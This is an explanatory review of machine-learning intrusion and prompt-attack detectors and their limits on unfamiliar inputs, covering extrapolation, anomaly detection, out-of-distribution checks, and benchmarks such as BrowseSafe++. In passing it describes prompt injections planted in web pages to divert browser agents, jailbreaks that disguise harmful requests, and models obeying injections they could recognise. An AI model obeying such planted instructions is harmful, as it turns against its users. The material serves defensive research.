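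Transformers also contain layer normalisation, which rescales the values inside a layer to a standard mean and spread. *Just One Layer Norm Guarantees Stable Extrapolation* (Ziomek, Whittle and Osborne, 2025) proves that a single such layer keeps the expected output of an infinitely wide network within fixed limits, however distant the input. In the paper's experiments with ordinary small networks, those without the layer continued the local trend, while those with it soon levelled off. The limits prevent infinite scores but still allow confident predictions, since a difference of 9 between two scores is well within any such limit and gives a probability of 0.9999.

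### Drift towards the average prediction

Inputs can also be unfamiliar without being extreme. For example, every pixel in an odd photograph may be within the normal range, and only the pattern is new. In *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023) studied shifts of this kind in seven image datasets and one dataset of product reviews. The more the test inputs differed from the training data, the closer the predictions tended to come to a single constant, which was roughly the best prediction a model could make without looking at the input. For a classifier, the best such prediction is the class proportions in the training data.

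They trace the drift to the inner layers, whose weights match patterns common in the training data. An unfamiliar input matches those patterns poorly, so its signal shrinks from layer to layer until the constants built into each layer dominate the output. If 90% of a detector's training examples were harmless, the attack probability it predicts for unfamiliar inputs would drift towards 0.1. That would raise an alarm at a threshold of 0.05 but not at 0.5.

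This finding need not conflict with the theorem on near-certainty, because the theorem concerns inputs that grow without limit and most of these inputs stayed within their usual range. Rocha and colleagues also attribute the difference to normalisation, the large number of features and the upper limit of 1 on probabilities. That limit doesn't prevent near-certain predictions, since a probability can still be 0.9999.

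The drift is probably the better guide for prompt detectors, because their features come from networks with normalisation. However, a single text dataset is weak evidence. Kang and colleagues found that the pattern did not hold for adversarial inputs, which are designed to mislead the model. This exception matters more in security than in most other fields.

### Why the training data can't settle the matter

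Fitting several models and keeping the one that does best on the data can fail to find the right continuation, because models that nearly agree on the data can differ widely outside it. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues, 2026) shows this by comparing sin(x) with the polynomial x − x³/3! + x⁵/5! − x⁷/7! + x⁹/9!. Between −π and π, the two never differ by more than 0.007. The sine is 0 at both 2π and 3π, while the polynomial is about 12 at 2π and about 796 at 3π.

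A tanh network trained on sine values between −π and π had an average error of 156% of the sine's average size when tested between π and 3π. A network trained on the polynomial instead had an error of 100.5% against the polynomial. Neither network continued the curve it was trained on, and the sine network levelled off, as tanh networks do.

When the same architecture took sin(x) and cos(x) as inputs instead of x, its error between π and 3π was only 0.3%. Its error inside the training window was also 0.3%, the same as for the network that used x, so the error there did not show which network would extrapolate well. Sine and cosine inputs are not always better, since the network that used them had an error of 99.8% when measured against the polynomial.

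Aguilar and colleagues also prove a limit on how reliably any test can use noisy examples to distinguish two such processes. For at least one of the two, the chance of identifying it correctly is at most Φ(ε√n/2σ), where ε is the root-mean-square difference between the processes inside the window, n is the number of examples, σ is the standard deviation of the noise and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the sine and the polynomial, ε is about 0.00145. With 1,000 examples and noise of 0.1, the limit is 59%, not much better than guessing. Reaching 95% would take at least 51,000 examples. Outside the window, one example at x = 5 would be enough to distinguish them, because the curves differ there by more than 1.

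The paper acknowledges that the sine and the polynomial can be told apart without noise, but infinitely many other curves pass through any finite set of examples. Cross-validation, which repeatedly tests a model on parts of the training data withheld from fitting, still did not resolve the choice in the paper's experiments. Similarly, when Lawal and colleagues tuned models on engineering data from the training range, the improvement there had almost no relation to the improvement under the largest shifts (rank correlation 0.04).

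Detectors have the same problem. More attacks with values between 7 and 9 would not help to choose between the earlier rules "above 5" and "between 5 and 10".

### When extrapolation succeeds

Extrapolation works when the model's form matches the process that produced the data. The function |x| consists of two straight lines that meet at zero, so a ReLU network trained on an interval around zero can continue it almost perfectly. The data must also show every bend. As Rocha and colleagues point out, a ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with fifty teeth, but a network trained on three of them has no information about the other 47.

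Xu and colleagues prove a similar result for linear functions. Given enough examples, an infinitely wide two-layer ReLU network learns the function everywhere if the training data extend in every direction from the origin. In their experiments, errors were much larger when one feature never varied or when some features had only one sign. They suggest that this also explains why misleading correlations do harm. If every camel in an image collection stands in a desert, the data don't show what a camel looks like elsewhere. A detector has the same difficulty if all the password guessing in its training data was aimed at one server, because those examples don't distinguish features of password guessing from features of that server.

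Suitable features can turn extrapolation into interpolation. The values of sin(x) and cos(x) repeat, so they place every new x on the circle that the training data already cover, as the clock face in the previous section does for times of day. Other transformations shorten the distance to the training data but don't remove it. In another experiment, Aguilar and colleagues trained models on noisy values of x² for x between 1 and 2 and tested them up to x = 10. Taking logarithms of both x and y turns the relationship into a straight line, and a linear fit to the logarithms had an error of 3.2% outside the training range. A neural network given the same logarithms had an error of 83.3% because it did not continue the line.

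An earlier anomaly detector rarely caught attacks that imitate normal traffic in the CIC-IDS2017 dataset. *Utilising Flow Aggregation to Classify Benign Imitating Attacks* (2021), by the same researchers, added features that summarise groups of network flows instead of describing each flow alone, and detection rose for every attack. Connections that look ordinary individually can reveal an attack when they are counted together. However, the new detector wrongly flagged 10 to 32% of harmless validation flows, depending on the threshold.

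A model can also predict a new case by recombining familiar parts. *Learning to Extrapolate to New Tasks* (Ousherovitch and Wang, 2026) gives an example in which the training data describe cannon shots at speeds from 30 to 60, and the task is to predict a shot at 65. A standard model levels off at the edge of its data and predicts that the shot will fall short. The paper's method combines a known shot at 60 with the effect of adding 5, which it has learned by comparing pairs of training shots. The method requires that the new task not be "fundamentally alien" to the old ones, and it often needs a few examples of the new task, which a defender facing an unknown attack does not have. Familiar parts are not always enough either, as the misses on Zaro's blended attacks showed.

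### What this means for a new attack

An unknown attack can share structure with known ones even if its features look quite different. *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization* (Guo, He and Morel, 2026) builds on a formula that Pedro Domingos published in 2020. According to this formula, the output of a model trained by gradient descent in very small steps is its output before training plus a weighted sum of contributions from all the training examples. An example contributes more if the model's outputs for that example and for the new input depend on the parameters in similar ways. Two inputs can therefore be far apart in feature space but similar in this sense. This can help a detector catch an unusual attack, but it can also link an attack to harmless examples.

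*From Zero-Shot Machine Learning to Zero-Day Attack Detection* (Sarhan, Layeghy and colleagues, 2021) tested network traffic detectors on attack classes missing from their training data. Most of these classes posed no great risk, but those with low detection rates had feature distributions clearly different from those of the other attacks.

A detector does not have to extrapolate to score some attacks, because their traffic lies among the harmless examples, and so it scores that traffic as harmless. Jibunoh and colleagues describe zero-day attacks that often look statistically normal, including those that exploit Heartbleed, a flaw that leaked the memory of servers using a common encryption library.

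A model also scores attacks that share no useful structure with its training data, but those scores depend on the model's form rather than on the attack. A ReLU network may rate such an attack 0.9999 harmless or 0.9999 hostile, depending on the direction in which it lies from the training data. A tree assigns it the value of whichever leaf it falls into, and a network with normalisation may return something close to the class proportions. These scores are arbitrary, but a fixed model gives the same input the same score each time, so a defender can take a known flow, push one feature beyond its training range and plot how the score changes. The plot shows where the detector would confidently raise no alarm, but checking whether it is right to do so requires examples from outside the training range.

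## Choosing what to train the detector on

A detector's scores are arbitrary far from its training examples, so which attacks it catches reliably depends largely on the choice of examples. The traditional options are to train on both known attacks and normal activity, or on normal activity alone. Later methods combine these two options, add expert knowledge of how attacks vary, or start from a language model already trained on a large amount of text about attacks. In 2010, Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson explained why training on normal activity alone had rarely worked outside research, and their argument is also useful for testing the newer methods.

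### Known attacks with normal activity

A detector trained on examples of both normal traffic and attacks only has to learn a boundary between two groups, a task that suits machine learning well. In *A Novel Contrastive Loss for Zero-Day Network Intrusion Detection*, Wilkie, Hindy and colleagues (2026) trained a plain neural network on normal flows and eleven classes of attack from Lycos2017, a corrected version of CIC-IDS2017. Its AUROC on those classes averaged 0.9996.

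They kept two more classes out of training. The network still reached 0.996 on SQL injection (slipping database commands into a web form), probably because the training data included two other attacks on web applications. It reached only 0.072 on Heartbleed, far below chance. Zaro's detectors were similarly uneven on families left out of training.

Adding attack examples helps only if they differ from one another. Guo, Meroño Penuela and colleagues (2025) point out in *KnowML* that the attacks in CIC-IDS2017 and two similar datasets vary little in structure because automated tools with fixed settings generated them. A classifier can do well on such data by learning the settings of one tool.

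A detector can also learn differences between attacked and harmless examples that have nothing to do with attacks. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for prompt injections, which are instructions planted in a web page to divert an AI agent that reads it. If the attacked pages in a training set come from forums and the harmless ones from news sites, a detector may learn to recognise forums. Chen, Zhang and colleagues therefore paired every attacked page with a copy of the same page without the injection, and rewarded the detector during training for scoring the attacked copy higher. Topic and layout are identical within a pair, so the detector can't use them to tell the copies apart. This method has no obvious equivalent for network flows, because removing the attack from an attack flow usually leaves nothing.

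### Normal activity alone

Dorothy Denning's *An Intrusion-Detection Model* (1987) supplied the idea behind most anomaly detectors. Denning assumed that exploiting a system's weaknesses involves using the system abnormally, so a record of normal use would be enough to reveal intruders. Somebody guessing passwords causes an unusual number of failed logins, and somebody using a stolen account may log in at odd hours or from a new place. The model kept a statistical profile of each user and flagged departures from it, such as a count too many standard deviations from its average. Denning left open whether a system could distinguish anomalies caused by intruders from other anomalies.

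When a detector is trained only on normal traffic, nobody has to collect or label attacks, and normal traffic is plentiful. In principle, the detector is as ready for an unknown attack as for a known one. Rimmer, Nadeem and colleagues (2022), in *Open-World Network Intrusion Detection*, consider this especially promising because attackers keep changing what they do. They also acknowledge that after some 40 years of work, intrusion detection systems of all kinds still regularly raise false alarms and sometimes miss intrusions.

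One result from Wilkie and colleagues' experiment clearly supports Denning's assumption. An autoencoder trained only on harmless flows reached an AUROC of 0.9998 on Heartbleed, where the classifier trained on eleven kinds of attack had failed. This is somewhat surprising, because Jibunoh and colleagues list Heartbleed among attacks that tend to look statistically normal. CIC-IDS2017 contains only 11 Heartbleed flows, all staged, and these evidently differed from the harmless traffic. The same autoencoder reached only 0.778 on SQL injection.

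### Sommer and Paxson's argument

Sommer and Paxson's *Outside the Closed World* (2010) begins with the question of why, despite a large research literature, hardly anyone used machine learning to detect intrusions in working networks, even though it worked well for recommending products, recognising handwriting and filtering spam.

Machine learning is good at finding things similar to those it has seen. An online shop, for example, recommends a book because customers with similar purchases bought it. If the shop used the same data to find anomalies, it would look for pairs of products that nobody buys together, and there are a great many such pairs. Spam filters have an easier task because they train on large samples of both spam and ordinary mail.

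A detector trained only on normal activity has one group of examples, and Sommer and Paxson conclude that it needs a near-perfect model of that group. In the earlier example with one feature, if harmless inputs lie between 1 and 3 and attacks between 7 and 9, a classifier trained on both can separate them with a threshold anywhere between 3 and 7. A detector trained without the attacks needs an accurate boundary for normal activity. If its threshold is 3.2 and one harmless connection in a hundred reaches 4, it raises a false alarm for each of those connections. Real traffic makes this harder because volumes, durations and the mix of applications vary enormously, even within one network over a few hours.

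The last difficulty is that even a perfect model of normal activity would only let the detector identify what is unusual, while the person who receives the alarm needs to know whether it is an attack. Unusual activity may be harmless, and an attack may look normal.

| | Looks ordinary | Looks unusual |
|---|---|---|
| **Harmless** | A laptop fetches a web page. Correctly, no alarm. | A new backup system copies every file on its first night. False alarm. |
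| **Harmful** | An intruder logs in with a stolen password during office hours. Missed. | One machine tries thousands of passwords in a minute. Correctly, an alarm. |

Making the threshold stricter or looser only trades false alarms for missed attacks, or the reverse. Sommer and Paxson thought that learning was better suited to finding variations of known attacks than to finding new ones, and that researchers had underestimated the difference. They did not argue that anomaly detection is impossible.

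A later version of the KnowML paper, *KNOWML*, measured the problem by fitting a Gaussian mixture, which represents normal traffic as a set of overlapping bell-shaped clouds, to harmless flows from CIC-IDS2017 and testing it on two attacks that flood web servers with requests. The model detected 93% of one attack and 94% of the other with a threshold that flagged about 11% of harmless traffic, but only 18% and 10% with a stricter threshold that flagged 0.1%. Most of the attack flows were only mildly unusual. The model scored flows on quantities such as bytes per second, which also peak when somebody streams a video or transfers a large file.

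### Learning what is normal with the help of attacks

Known attacks can help a detector learn which departures from normal matter. The contrastive loss that Wilkie and colleagues propose is one way to use them without teaching the detector that all attacks look like the known ones. Contrastive training fits a network that places similar examples close together and dissimilar ones far apart. Their network places each flow on the surface of a sphere with many dimensions. The distance d between two flows is (1 − c)/2, where c is the cosine of the angle between them, so d is 0 for the same direction and 1 for opposite directions. For each harmless flow, training minimises

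the average of d² over the other harmless flows + the average of (1 − d)² over the attack flows.

The left-hand average pulls harmless flows together, and the right-hand one pushes attacks towards the opposite side. An attack at a right angle to a harmless flow adds 0.25 before averaging, and one directly opposite adds nothing. No term compares attacks with each other, so nothing directly rewards the network for grouping them by type. After training, a flow's score depends only on its angle from the average harmless direction. An unknown attack can therefore raise an alarm without landing near the known ones, as long as it lands away from the harmless flows.

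| Method | Trained on | Known attacks | Heartbleed | SQL injection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain neural network | Normal and attacks | 0.9996 | 0.072 | 0.996 |
| Autoencoder (DAE-LR) | Normal only | 0.911 | 0.9998 | 0.778 |
| Autoencoder with clustering (DUAD) | Normal only | 0.935 | 0.987 | 0.884 |
| New contrastive loss (CLAD) | Normal and attacks | 0.9999 | 0.996 | 0.998 |

The figures are AUROCs averaged over 20 training runs. An autoencoder ranked Heartbleed slightly better than the new method did, and the plain network was almost as good on SQL injection. But the new method did well on both, which matters to a defender who doesn't know which kind of attack is coming. At thresholds that catch 95% of each missing attack, it flagged 0.7% of harmless flows for Heartbleed and 0.3% for SQL injection. These were only two classes, though, and both were among the rarest in the dataset.

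The network places an unknown attack according to the features it shares with the training examples. If it mostly shares features with harmless traffic, it lands among the harmless flows. If attacks were placed at random instead, the method could be expected to help, because in 100 dimensions the cosine between a fixed direction and a random one has a standard deviation of only 0.1, so a random flow would almost certainly land far from a tight cluster of harmless flows.

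This happened in *Latent Sculpting for Zero-Shot Generalization* (Thapa Chhetri, Kumar and colleagues, 2025), whose loss also packs harmless traffic into a compact cluster and pushes known attacks beyond a margin around it. The trained network had an F1 of 0.98 on known attacks in CIC-IDS2017. Among attacks absent from training, it caught none of the traffic from bots, which are infected machines under remote control, and at most one of 36 infiltration flows. These results contradict the paper's claim that the margin guarantees new attacks cannot overlap with normal traffic.

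They then fitted a density model to the harmless cluster and flagged flows in its sparse parts. This raised detection to 41–65% for bots and 44–97% for infiltration, depending on the random seed. The AUROC on all the withheld attacks averaged 0.913, but the model also flagged about 18% of harmless traffic. Known attacks had improved the representation, but the detector still needed a good model of normal activity, as Sommer and Paxson would have predicted.

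### Building in knowledge of how attacks vary

If an attack looks ordinary in every feature, one remedy is to measure different features. KnowML chooses these features using knowledge of attacks. A language model reads the code and documentation of 7,853 public software repositories and lists the options that each attack tool offers its user, on the assumption that every option is a choice an attacker can make. After merging duplicates, the method derives 214 features from these options. Some measure the effect of a single option, such as packet size. Others add up a quantity over all the machines that contact the same destination, since a distributed attack may be obvious only in the total. The rest track combinations of options that tools allow together. Experts still have to check how options translate into features.

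The detectors themselves train only on harmless traffic. *KNOWML* compares its features with three existing sets: the CICFlowMeter statistics, Kitsune's features and a standardised set based on NetFlow, Cisco's format for summarising traffic. The table gives F1 scores for a denoising autoencoder, which learns to rebuild inputs from corrupted copies and is tuned to flag at most 0.1% of harmless traffic.

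| Attack | NetFlow set | CICFlowMeter | Kitsune | KnowML |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nkiller2, a denial-of-service attack | 0.00 | 0.78 | 0.00 | 0.92 |
| Malformed web requests | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Distributed TCP flood | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Web flood against smart devices | 0.73 | 0.07 | 1.00 | 0.90 |
| Password guessing against smart devices | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.98 |
| Password guessing in CIC-IDS2017 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.45 |

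The Nkiller2 attack shows why the features matter. It shows up in one field of the packet header, which CICFlowMeter records and Kitsune does not. Changing Kitsune's model made no difference, because every model received the same features. The paper also used Kitsune's features to test two recent training methods designed for new attacks, on six attacks that Kitsune had missed completely. AOC-IDS, a contrastive method, stayed below 0.17 on all six. Trident, which adds classes as it encounters them, reached between 0.80 and 0.97 on three of them but flagged 21% of harmless traffic. Both scored zero on the other three. Contrastive training works by rearranging the information in the features, so it can't recover information that they omit.

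The headline results across 28 attack variants were as low as 0% for the baselines and up to 99% for KnowML, but there was some variation. On password guessing in CIC-IDS2017, KnowML's F1 was 0.96 with a Gaussian mixture but only 0.45 and 0.22 with the two neural models. In a few cases Kitsune's features did better, though usually with more false alarms.

A more important limit is that every variant belongs to one of three well-studied groups: TCP denial of service, web denial of service and password guessing. The knowledge graph covers tools for the same three groups, and Nkiller2 is one of the paper's motivating examples. The detectors were not trained on these attacks, but the people who designed the features knew about them. *KNOWML* says that the method can detect variants that extend or combine known strategies, but cannot anticipate vulnerabilities beyond these.

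This is good evidence for Sommer and Paxson's view that a designer must understand why a feature should separate attacks from normal use. A simple anomaly detector using features chosen this way worked at a very low false-positive rate. Automation makes their advice faster to follow. An analyst spending ten minutes on each repository would need more than 150 working days to read them all, while the automated process took 26 hours, followed by about a week of expert checking.

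### Asking a pretrained language model

A large language model's training data includes security reports, attack code and examples of malicious prompts, so it may cover attacks that are missing from a defender's own data. The model can also judge the purpose of an input, which an anomaly score doesn't measure, so it may help distinguish malicious inputs from ones that are merely unusual.

For network flows, the evidence so far is discouraging. *From Flows to Words* (Rehman, Shah and colleagues, 2025) converted flows to text and asked two small language models to classify them. The answers were unreliable without guidance, but a 7-billion-parameter model reached an F1 of about 0.78 on 200 flows when given instructions and flags based on domain knowledge. These models were far weaker than today's best, and the test did not separate familiar attacks from unfamiliar ones.

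*A Three-Axis Stress Test of LLM vs Classical ML* (2026) describes an earlier comparison that did test models on new attacks, by splitting the data by date so that those attacks appeared only in the test set. After further training on labelled flows, BERT, an early language model, beat the best conventional model by 5 percentage points when training and test data came from the same period. Every model did much worse on the later data. Models that were only given a prompt did substantially worse than those with further training. Pretraining on text probably helps little here because a row of packet counts has little in common with text.

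Results are better for malicious prompts, which are text. *Learning to Detect Unseen Jailbreak Attacks in Large Vision-Language Models* (2025) tested a detector on jailbreaks, which disguise a harmful request so that a model will answer it. The detector learned from plain harmful requests, without any jailbreaks, and relied on how a pretrained model represents unsafe requests internally. On six unseen kinds of jailbreak, its AUROC averaged between 0.97 and 0.98 for each of three models that accept both images and text. With a different collection of harmful requests, the averages were between 0.98 and 0.99.

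This is the most favourable result for pretraining, and it has a plausible explanation. A jailbreak changes the form of a request but has to preserve its harmful meaning, or the attacker gets nothing useful. If the model's internal representation keeps that meaning, the disguised request lands close to the plain one and the detector can interpolate. This would not work for an attack whose goal looks innocent. AUROC also doesn't measure the detection rate at a false-positive rate that a defender could accept.

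Prompt injections are harder to detect because an ordinary web page contains many legitimate instructions, such as button labels and help text. BrowseSafe++ contains 38,675 pairs of pages, of which 32,187 use injections that a deployed browser agent encountered on real websites between September 2025 and September 2026. Chen and colleagues asked 16 language models to classify the test pages in three text formats. They also trained a much smaller detector, BrowseSafe-Guard, on the paired pages.

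| Detector | F1 | Harmless pages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, prompted | 0.91–0.92 | 13.8–15.1% |
| GPT-5.5, prompted | 0.89–0.90 | 19.1–21.2% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, prompted | 0.84–0.87 | 3.8–4.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, prompted | 0.20–0.26 | 1.4–6.5% |
| BrowseSafe-Guard, trained | 0.93–0.98 | 1.4–7.4% |

GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the prompted models in every format. Judging by its figures, it caught about 97% of attacks in HTML pages, compared with about 80% for Claude Opus 5.5. A false alarm on one harmless page in seven would make a browser agent very tiresome to use. Even a model that understands the text and is familiar with attacks evidently still raises false alarms on harmless inputs that look odd.

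BrowseSafe-Guard largely avoids this trade-off with only 0.8 billion parameters, but its result does not measure detection of unknown attacks, because all 24 attack types appear in both the training and the test data. The selection of pages also favours recognisable injections. An existing classifier and a set of text patterns picked out candidate pages. Three language models then each voted twice on every candidate, and a page stayed in the benchmark only if at least four of the six votes were for an injection. One of these models, GPT-5.5, was also among those tested. An injection that all of these systems overlooked could not have entered the benchmark, so even the prompted models' detection rates may overstate how well they detect unfamiliar kinds of attack.

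A model that can recognise an attack also won't necessarily do so unasked. In 74% of cases where a model obeyed an injection during a task, the same model had flagged the page when asked to classify it. This is an argument for a separate detection step, whichever model performs it.

### Generated attacks and quick retraining

A defender who lacks examples of an attack can have a language model write them. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) trained detectors on prompts and answers generated from a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In an estimated 3,000 hours of attempts against an early version, no tester found a universal jailbreak, meaning one that extracted detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions. A later version increased refusals of ordinary users' requests by 0.38 percentage points. Generated examples are easy to produce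 and can cover many phrasings, topics and languages. But they are limited to what the list covers and the model generates, and Chen and colleagues warn that real injections can follow a different distribution from synthetic ones.

Generation is probably more useful once a real example is available. In *Rapid Response* (2024), Peng, Michael and colleagues took one example of each of several jailbreak strategies and had a language model write many more like it. Training a classifier on these cut the success rate of further attacks by a factor of more than 240 when they used the same strategies, and by a factor of more than 15 when they used altered versions. The difference suggests that the generated examples covered attacks similar to the original much better than less similar ones.

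*Jailbreaks Over Time* (Piet, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested retraining on ten months of dated conversations. A detector trained once got worse as jailbreaks changed. Retraining it every week on its own labels, with no new human labels, cut the share of jailbreaks it missed from 4% to 0.3%, at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. This worked because the jailbreaks changed slowly enough for last week's detector to recognise most of this week's. After a sudden change, the detector would have no correct labels for the new jailbreaks to learn from.

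Network detectors have comparable methods. Wilkie and colleagues mention an earlier contrastive network that could recognise a new attack from a few reference examples without retraining. *KNOWML* says adding a new attack to its graph is quick, although someone would still have to work out the matching features.

All of these methods are meant to catch a new kind of attack only after its first use. This is useful if attackers reuse what works, but much less so if a single success does most of the damage. Someone also has to notice the first attack. Since the detector missed it, the report has to come from elsewhere, such as a victim, another organisation or a routine check of inputs that raised no alarm.

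### Narrowing the scope

Sommer and Paxson's main advice was to give the detector a narrow task. A designer should first decide which attacks it should find, in what environment, and how much harm a missed attack would do. The designer should then identify features that ought to separate those attacks from normal use, with a reason for each, before choosing an algorithm. Sommer and Paxson thought that too many projects had started with an algorithm and then looked for a problem to apply it to. If a learned detector worked, they wanted its designers to find out why, since the answer might be a property that a simple rule could check.

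SQL injection illustrates the benefit. In Wilkie and colleagues' comparison, seven anomaly detectors that used general flow statistics had AUROCs between 0.69 and 0.88 for this attack. Rimmer and colleagues describe a much narrower approach, which uses the monitoring tool Zeek to profile the text that visitors normally send in web requests. Injected commands are easy to find because they contain characters that rarely appear in that text. The approach works because, for this one kind of input, the unusual requests are nearly the same as the malicious ones. It requires access to the unencrypted request and doesn't help against port scans.

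A defender can therefore cover more threats with several narrow detectors than with one meant to recognise every departure from normal. But their false alarms add up, and each detector covers only a threat that somebody has already thought of. Known attacks and domain knowledge are worth using wherever available, since the best results on attacks missing from the training data came from methods that used one or the other. Anomaly detection alone is easiest to justify where normal activity is monotonous, for example on a machine that performs one function and contacts the same few servers every day.

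## Adding a check for inputs unlike the training data

An out-of-distribution (OOD) check gives each input a second score, with its own threshold, that estimates how much the input differs from the detector's training data. The system acts on the detector's verdict if the input passes the check, and otherwise treats the input as unknown, for example by holding it for an analyst to review. Most checks reuse numbers the detector has already computed, so a defender can often add one without retraining the detector.

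*Open Set Intrusion Recognition for Fine-Grained Attack Categorization* tested an early version of this check on network attacks. It compared an ordinary support vector machine, which assigns every input to a known class, with one whose class probabilities fall to zero away from the training examples, so it can label an input "unknown". When recognising unknown attacks did not count towards the score, the ordinary version was slightly more accurate, at 91.1% to 90.1%. The other version scored higher once unknown attacks counted for about 7% of the score. The data dated from 1999, so the result supports the idea but is weak evidence of how well it would work on modern networks.

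### Four scores and their formulas

The simplest check flags an input when the classifier's confidence is low. Confidence here is the highest of the softmax probabilities p_k = e^(z_k) / (e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)), where z₁, …, z_K are the class scores.

The energy score is log(e^(z₁) + … + e^(z_K)), which is the negative of the energy, and a low value again means the input is unfamiliar. Adding 10 to every class score leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged but raises the energy score by 10, so the energy score keeps information about the overall size of the class scores that the softmax discards.

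The Mahalanobis distance uses the features φ(x) that the network computes just before the class scores. From the training data, the defender calculates the mean μ_c of each class and one covariance matrix Σ, which describes how the features spread around those means. The squared distance to class c is

d_c(x) = (φ(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (φ(x) − μ_c),

and the check flags an input if even the smallest of these distances is large. If the features are uncorrelated, d_c is the sum of the squared deviations from the mean, each measured in standard deviations. A small deviation therefore counts for a lot in a direction where the training examples hardly vary. For prompts, *TrajGuard* (2026) computes this distance between a language model's internal state and its states on benign prompts, and follows it while the model writes its answer.

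A generative model learns the distribution of the inputs instead of sorting them into classes. It assigns each input a probability density p(x), also called its likelihood, and the check flags inputs with low log p(x). The contrastive detector from the previous section, which scores a flow by its angle from the average harmless direction, is a simple case. Wilkie and colleagues show that this score is equivalent to a log-likelihood under a bell-shaped distribution on the sphere.

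These scores can give conflicting results for the same input. Suppose a detector has two learned features, u and v. Harmless training examples are normally distributed around (−2, 0), and equally many attacks are normally distributed around (2, 0), both with a standard deviation of 1 in every direction. The best classifier gives "harmless" the score −2u and "attack" the score 2u. It doesn't use v because v doesn't help separate the classes.

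Input A lies at (0, 0), halfway between the clouds. Both class scores are 0, so the highest class probability is 0.5. The squared Mahalanobis distance to either mean is 2² + 0² = 4. Input B lies at (2, 6), where u is typical of an attack but v is six standard deviations from its training mean. Its class scores are −4 and 4, so the probability of "attack" is 1/(1 + e⁻⁸) = 0.9997. The squared distance to the nearer mean is 0² + 6² = 36. The cutoffs in the table accept about 95% of familiar inputs.

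| Score | Unfamiliar if | Input A | Input B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest class probability | Below 0.85 | 0.50, unfamiliar | 0.9997, familiar |
| Energy score | Below 1.02 | 0.69, unfamiliar | 4.00, familiar |
| Squared Mahalanobis distance | Above 5.6 | 4, familiar | 36, unfamiliar |
| Density | Below 0.005 | 0.02, familiar | 10⁻⁹, unfamiliar |

Input A is ambiguous but fairly ordinary, and input B is unlike all the training data. The Mahalanobis distance gets both right, but only because v was among the features. A trained network often drops such a feature, since it contributes nothing to the classification.

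### What the scores measure

Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that this problem has no easy fix. Class probabilities and energy measure whether the model is unsure which known class to choose, and feature distances measure whether the input produces unusual features. A defender wants to know whether the input comes from a different source, but training a classifier only on the known classes does not require it to learn what would reveal that.

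In one experiment, researchers trained a network to distinguish aeroplanes, cats and trucks with 95% accuracy, then showed it dogs. Its task had not required it to tell dogs from cats, and the features of the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the familiar images with an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. Another small network, trained on cars and trucks, classified dogs as trucks as confidently as it classified real trucks.

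To find out how well any feature-based score could do, Li and colleagues trained a linear classifier on features from both familiar and foreign images, then tested it on other images from the same two sources. They call this classifier an oracle because a real check has no access to the foreign images. They applied it to four networks trained on ImageNet, using three foreign datasets: ImageNet-OOD (classes outside the usual thousand), Textures (surface patterns) and iNaturalist (plants and animals). On the harder datasets, even the oracle could not fully separate familiar from foreign images. They treat the remaining error as irreducible for any method that uses those features, but it is a limit only for linear classifiers, and a more flexible classifier might do somewhat better.

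Real checks performed well below the oracle, largely because they use every feature, including the many that don't help to distinguish the foreign images. When Li and colleagues kept only the feature directions that worked best for a given foreign dataset, the AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance rose by more than 10 percentage points on average. But they needed the foreign images to choose those directions, and directions chosen for one dataset did not transfer to others. For one network, the 32 directions that helped to detect ImageNet-OOD made it harder to detect Textures and iNaturalist.

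Lee and Kang (2026) measured the same problem on a larger scale in *Dataset Identity, Not Novelty*. They fitted linear checks on familiar and foreign features, then tested them either on new images from the same foreign dataset or on a foreign dataset left out of the fitting. They compared the results with a Mahalanobis-type score that has no adjustable settings.

| Known data | Fitted check, same foreign dataset | Fitted check, new foreign dataset | Score without fitting |
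|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 98.9 | 91.7 | 89.1 |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5 | 74.7 | 80.8 |

These are average AUROCs in per cent. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, the fitted check did worse on new foreign data than the score developed without any, because it had mostly learned to recognise particular datasets. An oracle's result can therefore be far higher than a defender could reach. Choosing a single constant on a separate validation dataset did not cause this problem, so modest tuning is safe.

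Balachandran (2026), in *Decodable but Not Detectable*, found a similar gap in 19 settings with images, documents and text. A classifier given labels for both groups reached AUROCs of 0.87 to 1.00, and no check fitted only on familiar data closed the gap. The paper also describes an easy mistake. One check scored 0.326 because office memos, the class meant to be unfamiliar, were still in the data used to fit it. After Balachandran removed the memos and retrained the model, the same check scored 0.911. Unnoticed attacks in network traffic recorded as "normal" could lower a check's score in the same way.

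Confidence is also a weak check because a model can be unsure about familiar inputs. Many ordinary ImageNet photographs show several objects, so more than one label is correct. Li and colleagues found that the AUROC for separating such photographs from ImageNet-OOD was only about 0.6. Conversely, networks were as confident about pictures of stripes as about familiar images. Across 14 networks and three foreign datasets, when the threshold on the highest predicted probability was set to accept 95% of familiar images, it also accepted 66.5% of foreign ones on average. Below, "miss rate" means the share of foreign inputs accepted when the check accepts 95% of familiar ones. For a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, the miss rate was about 95% on sentence pairs written from image captions, which is discouraging for prompt detectors.

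### Attempted repairs

Confidence and feature distance can each catch inputs that the other misses, so an obvious remedy is to combine them. In Li and colleagues' tests, adding the two scores helped some networks on the Textures dataset but gave no clear advantage on the others. If a foreign input has the same features as a familiar one, it also gets the same class scores, so the combined score can't distinguish them.

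Another repair, called outlier exposure, is to train the network on sample outliers. Training minimises the usual classification error plus α times a penalty, which is smallest when the network gives all classes equal probability on the outliers. Li and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 this way, with α = 0.5 and a separate collection of photographs as outliers. It became better at detecting images from most other datasets, but not handwritten digits, which look very unlike photographs. Its accuracy also fell by more than 10% on blurred, noisy or otherwise altered images of familiar classes, because it had learned to be unsure about anything unusual. An attack detector trained this way might become less certain about altered copies of known attacks.

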